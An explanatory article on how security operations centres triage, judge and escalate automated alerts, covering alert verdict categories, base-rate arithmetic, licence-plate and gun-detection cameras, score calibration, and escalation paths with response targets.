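# Human review of automated security alerts: escalation, responsibility and analysis before action

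## How a security alert is handled, from detection to action

An alert is a notice from an automated system that something may be a security threat. Antivirus programs, firewalls, email filters and login systems all raise alerts. A large organisation can receive tens of thousands in a day, and very few of these relate to a successful attack. After an alert, a person or another piece of software still has to work out what happened, choose a response and carry it out.

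In computer security, this work falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts the response. Its investigators are called analysts. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit company MITRE, there are thousands of SOCs and no two are organised in exactly the same way. Some belong to the organisation they protect, while others sell their services to many clients. A SOC can be small. The one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, studied in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, has nine people looking after thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users.

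### From the laptop to the queue

Suppose someone in an accounts department opens an invoice attached to an email. The document starts PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, and PowerShell downloads a program from an unfamiliar address.

The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. An endpoint is a device such as a laptop, phone or server. EDR continuously records which programs start on the device, what started them, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It compares this record with rules and models of malicious behaviour, and can stop a program or cut the machine off from the network. An office document that launches a command tool matches a very common rule, so the EDR software raises an alert listing the machine, user, program, time and a severity rating.

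The mail server, the firewall and the login system also keep logs, each in its own format, and an analyst needs all of them to get a full picture of what happened. A security information and event management system (SIEM) brings them together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance written with other national cyber agencies, defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data. The SIEM has to match fields that have different names in different logs, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress" for a sender's address. It then applies its own rules and filters to the combined data and compares activity with a baseline of normal business. In the invoice case, it might connect the laptop's alert with a mail log showing that forty colleagues received the same attachment.

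A SIEM can only analyse the data it receives. If an organisation forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and permissions), the SIEM cannot monitor the other two, so a lack of alerts is not evidence that those two are secure.

The alert now becomes a ticket, a numbered record in a queue, and waits for an analyst.

### Triage

Triage is the first examination of an alert. It ends when the analyst closes the alert or escalates it, which means passing it to someone with more skill or authority. Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers for this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division in which tier 1 does the triage, tier 2 investigates incidents in depth, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders who have not set off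 an alert.

Tier 1 is usually the most junior post, so the decision whether to pass an alert to senior staff often falls to the least experienced analyst. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial SOC in Eindhoven whose tier 1 analysts were university interns who stayed four to six months. At the American university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), most analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

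What does that person do? Together with senior analysts, Kersten and colleagues set out a procedure in four stages. They designed it for network alerts, but the questions carry over to the laptop fairly well:

- Is the alert relevant? The analyst checks how specific the rule is, how old it is, and whether the machine falls within what the SOC has agreed to monitor.
- What other alerts surround it? The same rule may have fired on the same laptop every Monday for a year. Or a second alert may report contact with a known criminal server a minute later.
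- What was going on at the time? Here the analyst reads the logs, looks at what the machine sent and received, and compares its behaviour before and after.
- Is there evidence of an attack, and did the attack succeed?

The researchers and the SOC's senior staff estimated that this takes about ten minutes per alert. Much of that time is spent looking up information. For a typical alert in the university SOC, an analyst looked up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, used the network's address records to find that machine's name, and then consulted a device register to find its owner. Banstola and colleagues, two of whom worked shifts as analysts, found that copying values between browser tabs took up much of a shift, while judging the ticket took a small fraction of it.

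### Verdicts

The evidence should support a verdict on what the alert shows. Sorting alerts into only real and false is too coarse for the work, and Yang and colleagues use four categories.

In a true attack, the attacker compromised the system or did damage. In an attack attempt, the attacker tried and failed. For example, the invoice was malicious, but the firewall stopped the download. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports the behaviour its rule describes, but the behaviour is legitimate. The accounts department might, for instance, have a spreadsheet that uses PowerShell to fetch exchange rates each morning. The last category is detection error, where a bad rule or bad data caused the system to flag harmless activity as an attack.

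People use "false positive" differently, which causes some confusion when they compare numbers. In the broad sense, it means any alert raised when there is no threat, including the one for the exchange-rate spreadsheet. Yang and colleagues use it only for detection errors. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can repair a faulty rule, but a rule that fires on a benign trigger is working as its author intended. Switching it off would also stop it from catching a criminal who uses the same technique. Closing the spreadsheet alert instead requires local knowledge about the accounts department.

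Commercial products offer similar categories. Microsoft requires analysts closing an incident in Sentinel, its SIEM, to choose one of five classifications: true positive, benign positive ("suspicious but expected"), false positive from incorrect alert logic, false positive from incorrect data, or undetermined. An answer on Microsoft's support site gives a penetration test, an attack that an organisation commissions against itself, as an example of a benign positive. The nearest label in Microsoft's Defender products is "Informational, expected activity". The "undetermined" option is useful because logs are often incomplete and even a good analyst will sometimes not know which classification is right.

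A false negative is a real threat that was missed, either because it raised no alert and so left no ticket to classify, or because somebody wrongly closed its alert.

### Escalation and containment

Suppose the tier 1 analyst finds no exchange-rate spreadsheet, sees that the unfamiliar address is two days old, and cannot rule out an attack. She escalates the ticket with her evidence. A tier 2 analyst finds the same program on a second laptop and concludes that the attack is real.

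The next step is containment, which means limiting a suspected attack. For a laptop, this is normally done by isolating it from the network. An analyst gives a command in the EDR console, and the EDR program on the laptop blocks every connection except its own link to the console, so that investigators can still examine the machine. Isolation cuts off both the intruder and the employee, who may have urgent work such as payroll, so the person who reaches the verdict may not have the authority to order it. Kersten and colleagues note that when a SOC serves outside clients, it has to convince a contact person that the threat justifies interrupting business. MITRE recommends that executives sign a written charter setting out the SOC's authority, and that staff agree on escalation paths before an incident.

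Software can take over some of these steps. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software applies playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for particular kinds of event. The Australian Signals Directorate's companion guidance for executives gives isolating the source of an event as an example. The software can misclassify ordinary activity as an attack and disrupt a working service, so the agency advises organisations to get accurate alerts from a SIEM before they buy a SOAR platform. Vendors can provide separate settings for individual actions. Palo Alto Networks' *MDE* playbook for false positives from Microsoft's endpoint software has a setting, off by default, that permits automatic reconnection of an isolated computer. The company's matching playbook for confirmed threats includes commands to quarantine a file, find other machines that hold it and open a ticket.

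Real incidents are less orderly than the invoice example. Yang and colleagues reconstructed one from November 2021, when an intruder got into a database server at the Illinois centre at 03:42 through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later the compromised server began scanning outside machines, 250 of them within five seconds, and the network monitor raised an alert. Another 1,100 alerts followed over the next few hours. The intruder also scanned machines inside the centre, but an automatic system blocked those scans without waiting for an analyst. Nobody acted on the alerts about the server until 07:11, three hours and 27 minutes after the first one, when an analyst recognised the incident and immediately cut the server off. About an hour later, outside services confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. Forensic analysts received a copy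 of the server in late December.

So the analyst contained the server before getting confirmation about the file, and long before anyone had a full account of the attack. An analyst can reach a verdict good enough to act on weeks before anyone can fully explain an attack.

### Four functions

Handling a security alert involves four functions that are easy to confuse. Detecting means noticing an event and raising an alert. Judging means reaching a verdict on it. Deciding means choosing a response, which may be to do nothing, and acting means carrying it out. The difference between judging and deciding is clearest when the stakes differ. The same malicious program might call for instant isolation on a receptionist's laptop, but for an hour of careful planning on the server that runs a hospital pharmacy.

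A person, a fixed rule, a statistical model that computes a score from past data, or a language-model agent can perform any of the four. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and run its own queries or commands step by step. The examples below illustrate what each would look like.

| | Fixed rule | Statistical model | Language-model agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
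| Detecting | Alert when one machine contacts 250 others in five seconds | Alert when a user's logins stray far from their usual pattern | Search of the logs for traces of a newly published attack | Employee's report of a strange pop-up |
| Judging | Closure of every alert from the company's own security scanner | Classifier trained on analysts' past verdicts | Verdict drafted from evidence in several systems | Analyst's verdict after reading the logs |
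| Deciding | Standing order to isolate any laptop with known ransomware | Isolation whenever estimated risk passes a threshold | Choice among several permitted responses | Shift manager's order |
| Acting | Router block on the sender's address | Slowing of a connection in proportion to its risk score | Account lock through a tool the agent can call | Technician who unplugs the cable |

Readers therefore learn almost nothing from the statement that "a human is involved" unless they know which row it refers to. At the Illinois centre, the automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 without an analyst, but people chose its rules, so a human was still involved in some sense. Human involvement is much stronger in the university SOC. A language-model agent gathers the evidence and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation, but its tools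 are read-only, so it cannot change anything in the SOC's systems, and an analyst has to close the ticket. Kersten and colleagues also describe commercial SOCs in which tier 1 analysts execute a fixed algorithm for each type of alert. A person is present when action is taken, but whoever wrote the playbook made the judgement, possibly months earlier and without having seen the alert.

Software has taken on these functions roughly one at a time. In the 1970s, security officers looked for misuse of a mainframe by reading its audit logs, the records of who had logged in and what they had opened. James P. Anderson's 1980 report for the US Air Force proposed automating part of that reading, and Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* described how a program could profile normal behaviour and flag departures from it. As software took over detection, people handled the alarms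 it raised. SIEM products collected those alarms in one place during the 2000s, and in the following decade EDR and SOAR automated more of the actions taken in response. People went on judging alerts themselves for longer. The research that Ndichu and colleagues survey, from 2015 to 2026, is mostly about automating that judgement. It includes models that suppress probable false alarms before they reach an analyst's queue, rank the rest, or join related alerts into one incident, and more recently language models that help with the investigation.

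### The same chain with a camera

AI gun detection on school cameras involves the same four functions, spread over more organisations. Software runs frames from the school's security cameras through an image-recognition model. When the model's score for "firearm" passes a threshold, the system raises an alert with the image, the place and the time. Typically a human reviewer then looks at the image. The reviewer may work for the school, or for the vendor in a monitoring centre hundreds of miles away, and has seconds to judge whether the object is a gun. If the reviewer confirms that it is, the alert goes to school administrators or security staff, and in some arrangements to the police. Someone then decides whether to lock the building down, send a member of staff to look, or call for armed officers, who carry out the response.

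The same verdicts apply to camera-based gun detection. A student with a pistol is a true threat. The holstered gun of a police officer who has come to give a talk is a benign trigger, since the model correctly detected a gun. An umbrella mistaken for a rifle is a detection error, and a gun that stays inside a backpack is a false negative, because it never appears on camera.

The reviewer has less room for a mistake than the analyst. The analyst with the suspicious invoice has logs, a history of earlier alerts and perhaps ten minutes, and if she isolates the wrong laptop, she can reconnect it. The reviewer has a picture or a few seconds of video. Once officers are on their way, a correction has to go from the reviewer to the school, then to the police dispatcher, and then to the officers before they reach the student.

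## How much a single alert is worth as evidence

The analyst with the suspicious invoice and the reviewer with a picture of a possible gun both have to judge how likely their alert is to be real. That depends on how rare real threats are as well as on how accurate the detector is. If software catches 90% of attacks and flags only one harmless event in a thousand, most people would trust its alerts, but about 98 of every 100 would be false alarms on a network where 20 events in a million are malicious.

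The reason is the base rate, the share of monitored events that are real threats. When threats are very rare, even a tiny error rate on the enormous number of harmless events produces more false alerts than true ones.

### Bayes' rule and the worked example

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that combines the base rate with the detector's accuracy:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

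The vertical bar means "given". P(alert | attack) is the detection rate, the share of attacks that raise an alert. P(alert | harmless) is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that raise one. The result on the left is the precision, the share of alerts that are real threats. Analysts want to know the precision, but product tests usually measure the other two rates.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain the base-rate fallacy, which is the mistake of ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive result. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of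 being ill.

He then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, and there are at most two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. So 20 records in a million are malicious. He assumed these figures because he had little data on how often real intrusions happened, but they give a usable base rate for an example.

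Suppose a detector examines a million events a day at this base rate and flags 90% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 20 malicious events, 18 raise an alert and two do not.
- Of the 999,980 harmless events, about 1,000 raise an alert.
- The SOC receives about 1,018 alerts, of which 18 are real, so the precision is 1.8%.

Triage at the Eindhoven SOC takes an estimated ten minutes per alert. At that rate, these alerts would take about 170 analyst-hours a day, enough to occupy 21 people for a full eight-hour shift. Axelsson's installation had one security officer, who probably had other duties.

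Changing the false-alarm rate, with everything else held fixed, gives the following results:

| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Analyst-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,018 | 0.2% | 1,670 |
| 0.1% | 1,018 | 1.8% | 170 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.002% | 38 | 47% | 6 |
| 0.001% | 28 | 64% | 5 |

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 18 false ones a day, a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%, or one mistake in roughly 55,000 harmless events. Catching all 20 malicious events while still flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones would only raise precision from 1.8% to 2.0%. Axelsson also concluded from his own figures that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does.

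He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. Ndichu and colleagues still treat his constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which people respond less strongly and more slowly when they receive too many alerts.

### A weak case built on strong evidence

An alert with 1.8% precision is useful evidence. It raises the chance that a given event is malicious from one in 50,000 to about one in 57. The event is still probably harmless, because malicious events are so rare to begin with.

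The effect of an alert is easier to see when Bayes' rule is written in terms of odds. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate, here 90% by 0.1%, gives a likelihood ratio of 900. This ratio measures how strongly an alert favours an attack over a harmless explanation. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the alert by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 50,000 become 900 to 50,000, or about 1 to 56.

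If a second detector, just as good but looking at something unrelated, raises an alert about the same event, the odds go up by another factor of 900, to about 16 to 1, and the probability of an attack becomes 94%. This is why it makes sense for a SIEM to bring alerts together, and why analysts following the Eindhoven procedure look for surrounding alerts before they read the logs in detail.

The second alert has this effect only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and often they don't. Two rules that react to an office document starting PowerShell will both fire on the accounts department's exchange-rate spreadsheet, so the second alert adds almost no evidence. An alert for contact with a known criminal server would add much more, since the spreadsheet would not normally contact one. An analyst who counts alerts without checking what triggered them can become very confident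 because of five alerts that all report the same fact.

The absence of an alert is harder to interpret. In the example, an event that raises no alert has about a 99.9998% chance of being harmless, almost entirely because attacks are rare. With a detector that never raised any alerts, the chance would still be 99.998%. At the Illinois centre, the break-in to the database server raised no alert, and only the scanning that followed revealed the intruder.

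*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alert is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies based on waiting time as a middle course. An organisation can also use its ten minutes of triage to gather a second, independent piece of evidence.

### What counts as one event

A false-alarm rate depends on the unit the detector examines, and vendors and researchers can choose different units. Axelsson grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. The base rate stays the same, because the 20 malicious records become two malicious events. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision also stays at about 2%, but the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. A buyer who hears "one false alarm in a thousand" therefore can't estimate the workload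 without knowing which unit the vendor used.

The unit also affects what happens when a SOC can't keep up. Suppose the SOC in the worked example has four analysts, each working eight hours. At ten minutes an alert, they can examine 192 of the day's 1,018 alerts. Nobody would reach a decision on the other 81%, a share that Ndichu and colleagues call the uninvestigated rate. If the analysts picked alerts at random, they would examine an average of three or four of the 18 real ones.

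That is less bad than it sounds if the 18 alerts belong to two attacks that raised nine each. The analysts would then have about an 85% chance of opening at least one of the nine alerts from a given attack. An attack that raises only one alert has a 19% chance of being seen. So a high share of unexamined alerts is much more dangerous when attackers are quiet, and SOCs have most reason to worry about quiet attackers. (Real analysts don't pick at random, of course. They usually start with the alerts that the software rates as most severe, which helps exactly as much as the ratings are any good.)

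### What studies of working SOCs found

Axelsson's figures were hypothetical. Studies of working SOCs broadly support his concern about volume, but they differ on whether "false positives" is the right term for the problem.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs in the United Kingdom, Bulgaria and India. Five of the SOCs sold security monitoring to clients. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve called the number of alerts from most intrusion-detection systems overwhelming. Five said that their tools frequently missed security events, and six disagreed.

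These numbers are small, and the researchers made no claim of statistical significance. They recruited through senior managers, some of whom asked to see the survey before forwarding it. The study collected practitioners' opinions, so the 99% in its title is not a false-positive rate measured from any SOC's alert logs.

In interviews, practitioners complained about false positives but attributed most of them to benign triggers, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system depends on it.

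P(alert | harmless) includes both detection errors and benign triggers, and better rules reduce only the detection errors. To stop the Java alerts, somebody has to give the system a list of the machines the organisation has decided to tolerate, and keep it up to date. If most false positives are benign triggers, then much of the reduction from 0.1% to 0.002% depends on local knowledge that a vendor can't supply.

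Benign triggers also repeat. Axelsson's calculation gives each false alarm the same weight, but the spreadsheet that triggers an alert every morning may take ten minutes to investigate the first time and ten seconds the two-hundredth. The 170 hours in the worked example are therefore probably too high for a SOC that keeps good notes, and about right for one where each shift has no record of earlier investigations.

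Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, had earlier seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They invited 57 people from 46 companies and interviewed the 18 who agreed, a mix of analysts and managers from six industries. None of the 18 considered false positives in automatic detection a major issue. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that the SOC couldn't see enough of the network and its devices. One manager at a company that sold SOC services described alerts from client devices that the company had never agreed to monitor.

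Yet five of the same 18 people were seriously concerned about the volume of unfiltered, unrelated and uncorrelated alert data. Most of that volume would count as false positives in the broad sense, so part of the disagreement is probably about what the term means. An analyst who reserves "false positive" for a broken rule can truthfully say that false positives are rare and that she has far too many alerts. The two studies also used different questions, and a person can agree that her tools often raise false alarms without ranking this among her biggest problems. Poor visibility also makes every alert slower to close, because an analyst who can't find out what a machine is or who owns it can't tell a benign trigger from an attack.

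The Illinois centre is the best source so far for measured alert volumes. Yang and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts there over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. Ndichu and colleagues report from that study that only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, related to true attacks, far below the 1.8% in the worked example. But the other 99.99% include many failed attempts by real attackers, and those alerts are not mistaken. They are more useful to a SOC that wants to know who is trying to break in than to one that only wants to know who succeeded.

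Claims about how many alerts SOCs receive and how many nobody examines usually come from industry surveys, which deserve caution. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, for instance, reported on a Vectra survey of hundreds of security professionals, who complained that an overwhelming number of false positives caused burnout and let real threats slip through. Vectra sells threat-detection software, so it benefits when buyers believe their existing tools are poor. The complaint matches what Alahmadi and colleagues heard, but a respondent's impression of how many alerts go unread is much weaker evidence than a count from the ticket queue.

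### A million alerts in Oakland

Alerts from licence-plate cameras can test these ideas outside computer networks. The police in Oakland, California, use about 290 cameras from Flock Safety. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software compares the plates with hotlists, which are lists of plates that police are looking for, and raises an alert when it finds a match.

The police department's annual report for 2025, dated 17 April 2026, is in the papers for the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The cameras made 638,747,333 plate reads that year and raised 1,099,837 alerts, about one for every 580 reads and 3,000 a day. The alerts break down as follows:

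| Source of the hotlist entry | Alerts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Official lists: stolen plates | 620,331 |
| Official lists: stolen vehicles | 33,235 |
| Official lists: vehicles linked to felonies | 3,779 |
| Oakland police's own lists | 111,587 |
| Other departments' lists | 330,905 |

(The department's text mixes up some figures for 2024 and 2025. The felony figure here is the one that makes the official lists add up to their stated total of 657,345.)

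The department has left notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles switched off because it doesn't have enough officers to respond to them alongside emergency calls. Those alerts made up 59% of the year's total. Officers do respond to felony alerts, about ten a day. The police would like to receive stolen-vehicle alerts during quieter hours, but Flock had not yet built that feature at the time of the report.

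The police report doesn't support the Hungarian news site Origo's description of the alerts as false, or the view of several commentators that the total proves the cameras don't work. A car with a stolen plate raises a correct alert at every camera it passes. If the driver passes six cameras on the way to work and six on the way back, three weeks of daily driving produce 252 correct alerts about one stolen plate.

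Carscoops (2026) quoted a critic who said that only 3,000 cars had been stolen and that Flock had sent 70 times as many alerts. That would be 210,000 alerts, but the two official police categories for stolen plates and vehicles total about 650,000, or more than 200 for each of those cars. Even the corrected ratio is hard to interpret, because thieves steal plates without stealing the car, and Oakland's hotlists draw on state and national databases that include thefts elsewhere. The critic was right that the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of stolen cars. To learn how many threats the alerts represent, someone would have to count distinct plates.

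The number of alerts also depends on how many plates people put on the lists. In the second half of 2024, when the cameras had just come into service, other departments' lists produced 28,600 alerts. In all of 2025 they produced nearly twelve times as many, while plate reads rose only 3.4-fold. Alerts from Oakland's own lists rose nineteenfold. People were using the cameras to look for more vehicles; the cameras had not become less accurate. A SOC likewise gets more alerts when its engineers write more rules.

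Nobody can work out from the published totals what share of Oakland's alerts were correct. The department recorded 162 arrests, or one for every 6,800 alerts, but this is not a precision figure. Some arrests followed searches of old images, other departments keep their own records of results, and nobody responded to the alerts that were switched off. An alert that led to no action may also have been correct. In a letter published by the ACLU of Northern California, campaigners against the cameras cited a study of Oak Park in which 99% of alerts led to no police action. The same objection applies to that figure, because it measures how police responded to the alerts rather than whether they were correct.

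Oakland's policy warns that the software may misread a plate, and that the hotlist may be out of date because the official databases change more often than the department downloads them. A car that its owner has already recovered can still be on the list. Officers must therefore check the plate, make, model and colour by eye before a stop. Each check adds fairly independent evidence, since a misread digit is unlikely to lead to another car of the same make and colour.

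### What "95% confidence" means

Many detectors attach a score to each alert. A gun-detection system might show the reviewer an image labeled "firearm, 95%". That score may not mean there is a 95% chance that there is a gun.

An image-recognition model computes a score for each possible label, usually between 0% and 100%. Training raises the score for the correct label but does not guarantee that the score matches how often the model is right. A model whose scores do match is called calibrated: about 95% of the images it scores at 95% for "gun" contain a gun. An uncalibrated score can still be useful for deciding which image to look at first, but a score of 95% then only ranks an image above one scored at 90%.

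Even a well-calibrated score depends on the base rate of the images used to calibrate it. Suppose a vendor tests its model on a collection in which half of the images contain a gun, and exactly 95% of the images scored at 95% contain one. The odds for those images are 19 to 1, and since the collection began at even odds, the score has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the model is then used where one image in 50,000 contains a gun, the same likelihood ratio gives odds of about 19 to 50,000, so the chance that a "95%" image shows a gun is about one in 2,600.

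The vendor can correct for this if it knows the base rate at the school and if the school's harmless images resemble those in its collection. Neither is certain. Images from a school corridor may differ in lighting, camera angles and everyday objects such as umbrellas. Axelsson's medical test is a simpler example that can mislead in the same way. "99% accurate" described the test's results on people whose health was already known, but the patient wanted to know whether he was ill.

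An organisation can check calibration with its own records by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group were real. A SOC with a thousand alerts a day can do this within weeks if analysts have examined a fair sample of the alerts at every score and reached sound verdicts. A single school can't do this because it may go for years without a real gun in front of a camera. Its records will show how often high scores were wrong but almost nothing about how often they were right. The vendor could pool results from many schools if the schools report what they found.

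The score also applies only to the label. A perfectly calibrated model may label a visiting police officer's holstered gun "firearm" with 95% confidence, even though the officer is no threat to the school. Similarly, an EDR tool may report with 95% confidence that an office document started PowerShell but have no information about whether the accounts department wanted it to. A severity rating describes how bad the event would be if it were an attack. Someone deciding whether to respond needs the probability of a threat, the severity, and the harm that a mistaken response would do.

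## How alerts are passed to someone who can act

An analyst who can't settle an alert, or who lacks the authority to act on it, has to escalate it while there is still time to limit the damage. An escalation path is a set of rules, agreed in advance, for getting the alert to someone who can take over. It covers how urgent each kind of alert is, who receives it, how long they have to respond, and who gets it next if they don't.

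The American standards institute NIST distinguishes "escalation" from "elevation" in its current guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Escalation means adding resources or changing time frames, such as having a second analyst join the investigation. Elevation means bringing in a higher level of management, such as the finance director. In everyday use, "escalation" covers both. For example, the Department for Education's *Triage and analysis*, guidance for schools in England, advises the senior leader responsible for technology to "escalate" an unclear case to the rest of the leadership team.

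### Notifying and escalating

Escalating an alert means giving someone responsibility for the next step, while notifying them only gives them information. An escalation is complete only when the recipient has accepted that responsibility. The difference is easy to see when the recipient does nothing. If the head of accounts ignores an email about one of her laptops being offline, the response carries on without her. But if the on-call manager ignores a request to isolate a laptop, it stays connected to the network, so somebody has to notice that the manager hasn't replied and try another person.

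Nelson and colleagues use "notification" more narrowly, to mean formally telling customers, employees, regulators and others about an incident. They distinguish it from coordination, which is communication among the people involved in the response. They recommend written procedures for both that set out what staff must report, to whom and when.

If an organisation sends an urgent alert to one mailing list that includes both the people who can act and those who only need to know, each recipient can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it. An escalation therefore needs one named owner at a time, and everyone else should get a copy clearly marked as information. Similarly, when organisations report attacks to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), staff sort the reports by severity and assign a lead from the incident team to each one they class as significant.

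### Severity levels and response targets

Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents first come, first served, because response teams have limited resources. For example, suppose a SOC gets 200 alerts a day, each takes ten minutes, and one analyst is on duty at any time. The alerts need about 33 hours of work a day, but the SOC has only 24. If analysts take alerts in order of arrival, the backlog after a week is about 65 hours, so a new alert waits more than two and a half days, however serious it is.

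Suppose that 20 of the 200 alerts are urgent and the analyst always handles those first. These take little more than three hours a day, so the analyst gets to most of them within minutes, even though the SOC as a whole is badly short of staff. Of the other 180 alerts, about 56 a day never get looked at, and severity levels determine which ones.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at such levels when it investigated a breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), they typically run from P1 (critical) to P5 (low), and there is no common standard for assigning them. Each organisation has to define its own levels from its knowledge of its systems and the risks it will accept. The school guidance uses just two factors, impact and urgency. Nelson and colleagues give a longer list of examples:

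- how critical the affected machine or service is
- the effect on the organisation's work
- the effect on its data
- how far the attack has progressed
- who the attacker appears to be
- how easily the organisation could recover

The program in the malicious invoice might be a P3 on a spare laptop at reception, but it is a P2 on the laptop of a clerk who can approve payments, because of what the intruder could reach from there. If the program then starts collecting passwords, the alert should become a P1 because the attack has progressed, even though the laptop is the same. The severity must therefore be able to change after the ticket opens. The EDR software can't identify which clerk approves payments unless someone has given it, or the SIEM, a list.

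Each level then gets a response target, often in a service-level agreement (SLA), a document that sets the standard of service a team should provide. Capita's target was to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within one hour. The ICO compared this with 16 other SOC services on a government marketplace. Their targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged about 68 minutes. The ICO found no standard or guidance that sets a specific response time for each category.

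The NCSC's *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* (2022) describes the role of a SOC as limiting the damage from attacks that get past preventive controls. This suggests that a SOC should base its time target on how quickly an attacker can do damage. The ICO cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers take an average of one hour and 58 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another. A four-hour target is too slow for an attacker of average speed. A one-hour target leaves some margin, but less than the average suggests, because some attackers are much faster.

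A response-time target can be nearly useless if it doesn't define "respond". A SOC could stop the clock when an analyst opens the ticket, reaches a verdict or isolates the machine, and these may be hours apart. Vendors may count differently, so the comparison of 16 services is rough. Separate targets for acknowledgement, verdict and containment avoid the problem.

A percentage target sets no time limit for the alerts that miss it. A SOC that answers 95 of its 100 urgent alerts in ten minutes and forgets the other five for a week has met a 95% target. Attackers have the most time to act when an alert misses the target, so an escalation path needs a separate rule for those alerts.

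### When the recipient doesn't answer

In automatic re-escalation, the ticketing software sends the alert to a named person, who must acknowledge it by a deliberate action such as pressing a button or answering a call. Delivery is not enough, because a phone can receive a message while its owner is asleep. If that person does not acknowledge the alert in time, the software contacts the next person on the list, and so on. The ticket keeps its original deadline throughout.

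Back-up contacts make it much less likely that an urgent alert goes unanswered. If each person on the list answers within five minutes 80% of the time, one alert in five goes unanswered with one contact, one in 25 with two, and one in 125 with three. Trying all three takes at most 15 minutes. These figures assume that the three fail to answer for unrelated reasons. The second and third contacts add very little if all three are at the same event, or all rely on a company phone system that the attacker has shut down, so it is worth having a contact method that doesn't depend on the company network. NHS England's *Principle D1 response and recovery planning* advises health organisations to put back-up contacts in their response plans because people may be unavailable.

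The person who answers an alert at night also needs the authority and access to act on it. If only the finance director may disconnect payroll machines and the director has no deputy, alerts about those machines reach nobody who can act once the director goes home. An organisation can appoint a deputy, pay an outside SOC to cover the nights, give the night analyst standing permission to isolate certain machines, or let software isolate them automatically. Nelson and colleagues recommend that a contract with an outside SOC define the provider's authority to act for the client, including any limits on decisions such as immediately switching off a service.

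Shift changes are another weak point, because an analyst who has acknowledged a ticket may go home before finishing it. Each open ticket has to pass to a named person on the next shift, who accepts it. A good handover note contains the items that Nelson and colleagues suggest tracking for every incident: a summary, the indicators of compromise (traces, such as a file name or an address, that would reveal the same attack elsewhere), the status and expected finishing time of each task, and the next steps. The deadline should stay the same after the handover, because if it resets with every shift, a ticket can stay open indefinitely without missing its target.

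### What the message has to contain

The analyst with the invoice case could write to the on-call manager: "Suspicious PowerShell activity on FIN-22, please advise." The manager would then have to find out what FIN-22 is, how sure she is, and what she wants him to do. A better message would be something like this:

"Please decide by 19:40 whether I can isolate FIN-22, an accounts laptop. At 18:40 an emailed invoice started PowerShell, which downloaded a program from an address that is two days old. I think this is an attack but have not confirmed it. Isolating the laptop would stop the clerk approving payments from it tonight, but she can use another one. Forty colleagues got the same email, and I have not checked their machines yet. I'm on extension 4410."

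The analyst's message begins with the request and the deadline. She separates what the logs contain from what she thinks they mean, and states her uncertainty. She includes the downsides of acting, which the manager has to weigh and which no EDR alert includes. She also lists the work she hasn't done, so that he doesn't assume the other forty machines are safe.

If an analyst discovers that an alert was harmless, everyone who received the escalation has to get the cancellation and acknowledge it, as with the original message. At Kenwood High School near Baltimore in 2025, for example, the principal did not see that reviewers had cancelled a gun alert.

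### A sample path for one alert

Suppose the clerk opens the invoice at 18:40 on a Friday and the shift ends at 20:00. Within 10 minutes of a P2 alert, this SOC requires an acknowledgement, within 30 minutes a verdict or a request for help, and within 60 minutes containment. These times are invented, but a real escalation path needs to set a limit for each of the same steps.

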